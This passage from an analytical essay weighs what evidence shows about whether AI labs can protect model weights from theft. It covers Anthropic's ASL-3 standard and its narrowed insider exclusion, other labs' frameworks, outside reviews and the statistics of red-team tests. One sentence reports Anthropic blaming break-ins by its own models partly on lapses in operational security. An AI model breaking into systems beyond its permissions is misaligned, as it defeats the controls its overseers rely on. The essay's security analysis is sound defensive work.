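Even a completed goal may leave the weights no safer. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of information security. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had done so, but this goal could be met before the projects produced any results. Anthropic marked another goal, "world-class internal red-teaming", as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes this red-teaming as attempts to get around the model's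 safeguards against misuse, rather than attempts to steal something. A person can get around those safeguards without access to the weights.

Anthropic's plans from October 2024 are more informative because they name specific measures. Nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to use a hardware device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire. The company would also plant fake weights that set off an alarm if anyone touched them. These measures would reduce the number of people who can copy the weights at any moment and raise the chance of detecting a theft. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

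In May 2025 the company went further and claimed to meet a security standard, releasing Claude Opus 4 under "ASL-3" protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them. ASL, or AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, the test was whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". The later standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and states that attack many targets at once, but not states that single out Anthropic.

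Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it claimed to meet it. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to address. From then on, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The exclusion seems to cover employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, who are best placed to copy them. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. It is also unclear how the policy treats the staff of Amazon and Google, whose cloud services offer Claude to customers.

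Even if Anthropic meets ASL-3 perfectly, outsiders can't infer from this whether it could stop a targeted operation by a state. Anthropic hasn't claimed otherwise. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it quoted RAND's judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible" and said that a single company might be unable to put the strongest protections in place.

Google DeepMind's security recommendations use RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommended SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are not claims that Google DeepMind had reached those levels.

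OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires security controls for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and hacking. It lists types of control but doesn't match them to RAND's classes of attacker, so an outsider can't tell from it whether OpenAI aims to stop OC3 or OC4 attackers. OpenAI's claim to be one of the most targeted organisations in the world doesn't show which class it aims to stop either.

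### Outside checks and expert estimates

A company's claim of compliance is reliable only if the company knows its own systems well. Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models, show that this knowledge can be incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later admitted that its February 2026 report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models. It raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and said that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. The gap had lasted eleven months, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's August report.

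A company that can overlook a whole platform when it assesses misuse can also overlook a copy of its weights, though this mistake did not concern weights. An outside tip in April alerted Anthropic to a second problem, involving a few contractors at data-labelling firms. It isn't clear whether this was the Mythos access. Admissions like these deserve more trust than reassurances, because a company has little to gain from inventing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains another, in which the company blamed the break-ins by its own models partly on "a failure of operational security".

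Outside reviewers can catch such mistakes, but only in the parts they examine. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. This useful correction shows that the reviewers were willing to disagree with Anthropic, but it concerns a different section from the one on weight security, which takes up about two pages of a report more than 100 pages long. The review also doesn't apply to Mythos Preview, which was a more attractive target for thieves than any model it did cover.

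External review was still optional for Anthropic's models in February 2026. In April the company allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in its governance, to request a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports. Such a review would be most informative about theft if the evaluator could inspect the access logs and count the people able to copy the weights. Reading the developer's description of its controls would be a much weaker check.

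| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | Example | What it can show about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Anthropic's goal of preventing theft | What the company intends |
| Claim of compliance | Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | That the company believes it can stop the attackers the standard covers |
| Outside review | METR's review, if it had covered weight security | Whether the company's reasoning and records support its claim |
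| Outside attack on the weights | A series of tests by a team of known skill | How often attackers of that skill succeed |

Expert estimates are hard to place in the table because experts differ in what they have seen. Sella Nevo's remark about the number of people with access dates from mid-2024, and Miles Brundage's doubts about stopping states date from early 2025. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those in the two lowest levels for insights. They thought developers could probably start on the third level now, but that the top two might require government help.

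These estimates all suggest that laboratories can defend against common criminals better than against states, but they aren't independent, because Nevo is an author of both RAND reports. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described what each level would require and left developers to compare themselves with it, rather than setting out to grade any laboratory. "Might already" is a guess about the industry, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding that OpenAI or Google has reached the second level.

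### What a failed or passed test proves

If testers hired by a developer can copy its weights with an amateur's resources, more capable attackers could too. Such a result establishes a weakness without requiring an estimate of how skilled the strongest attackers are. The same reasoning applies to the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu.

A single successful test attack doesn't establish how often attacks would work. If testers succeed once in ten attempts, a 90% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.5% to 39%. The developer will normally repair the weakness the testers used, so the result describes the system before the repair.

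A failed security test also reveals weaknesses only in the systems the testers reached. The start-up Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic in October 2026 showed that some of the company's business systems were vulnerable to a small team using AI agents. It did not show that the model weights were well protected, because there is no public evidence that Cathedral tried to reach them.

A passed test puts an upper limit on how often attackers like the testers would succeed, but not on how often a state would. Unlike a state, hired testers can't threaten an employee's family or spend three years as an exemplary employee before copying anything, and they rarely get to tamper with hardware at a supplier's factory. A laboratory could pass every test and still be defenceless against one of these methods.

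Such tests still provide some evidence about security against states, because a laboratory that keeps out criminals has probably taken more care in general. Suppose that half of all laboratories are strong and half are weak. A strong laboratory stops an OC3 team 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, while a state's OC5 operation succeeds against 40% of strong laboratories and 95% of weak ones. Before any test, the OC5 operation has a 67.5% chance of succeeding against a given laboratory. If the laboratory then stops an OC3 team once, the chance that it is strong rises to 80%, and the OC5 operation's chance of success falls to 51%.

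Passing more OC3 tests would bring this figure closer to 40%, but never below it. The 40% is an assumption about what states can do to strong laboratories, and no number of OC3 tests can show whether it is right, because the laboratory would get the same results if the true figure were 90%.

Testing security against state-level attacks would be extremely expensive. Showing that OC4 operations succeed less than 5% of the time would require 60 failed attempts. By RAND's upper limits, those would take 6,000 person-years and cost $600 million, and the same test for OC5 would cost $60 billion. Results also go out of date as attackers improve. According to ai.rud.is, the growing ability of AI models to hack was the main reason for changes in Anthropic's August 2026 report, including in its appendix on weight security.

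Developers can make tests more relevant to attacks by states by letting testers skip the hardest steps. For example, a developer can give testers an employee's account, rather than asking them to recruit an employee, and see whether they can copy the weights. Anthropic said in its 2024 plans that outside testers would simulate insiders and tampered software in this way. If testers with this access fail in all 60 attempts, their success rate is probably below 5%, though a real spy with the same access might have better tools.
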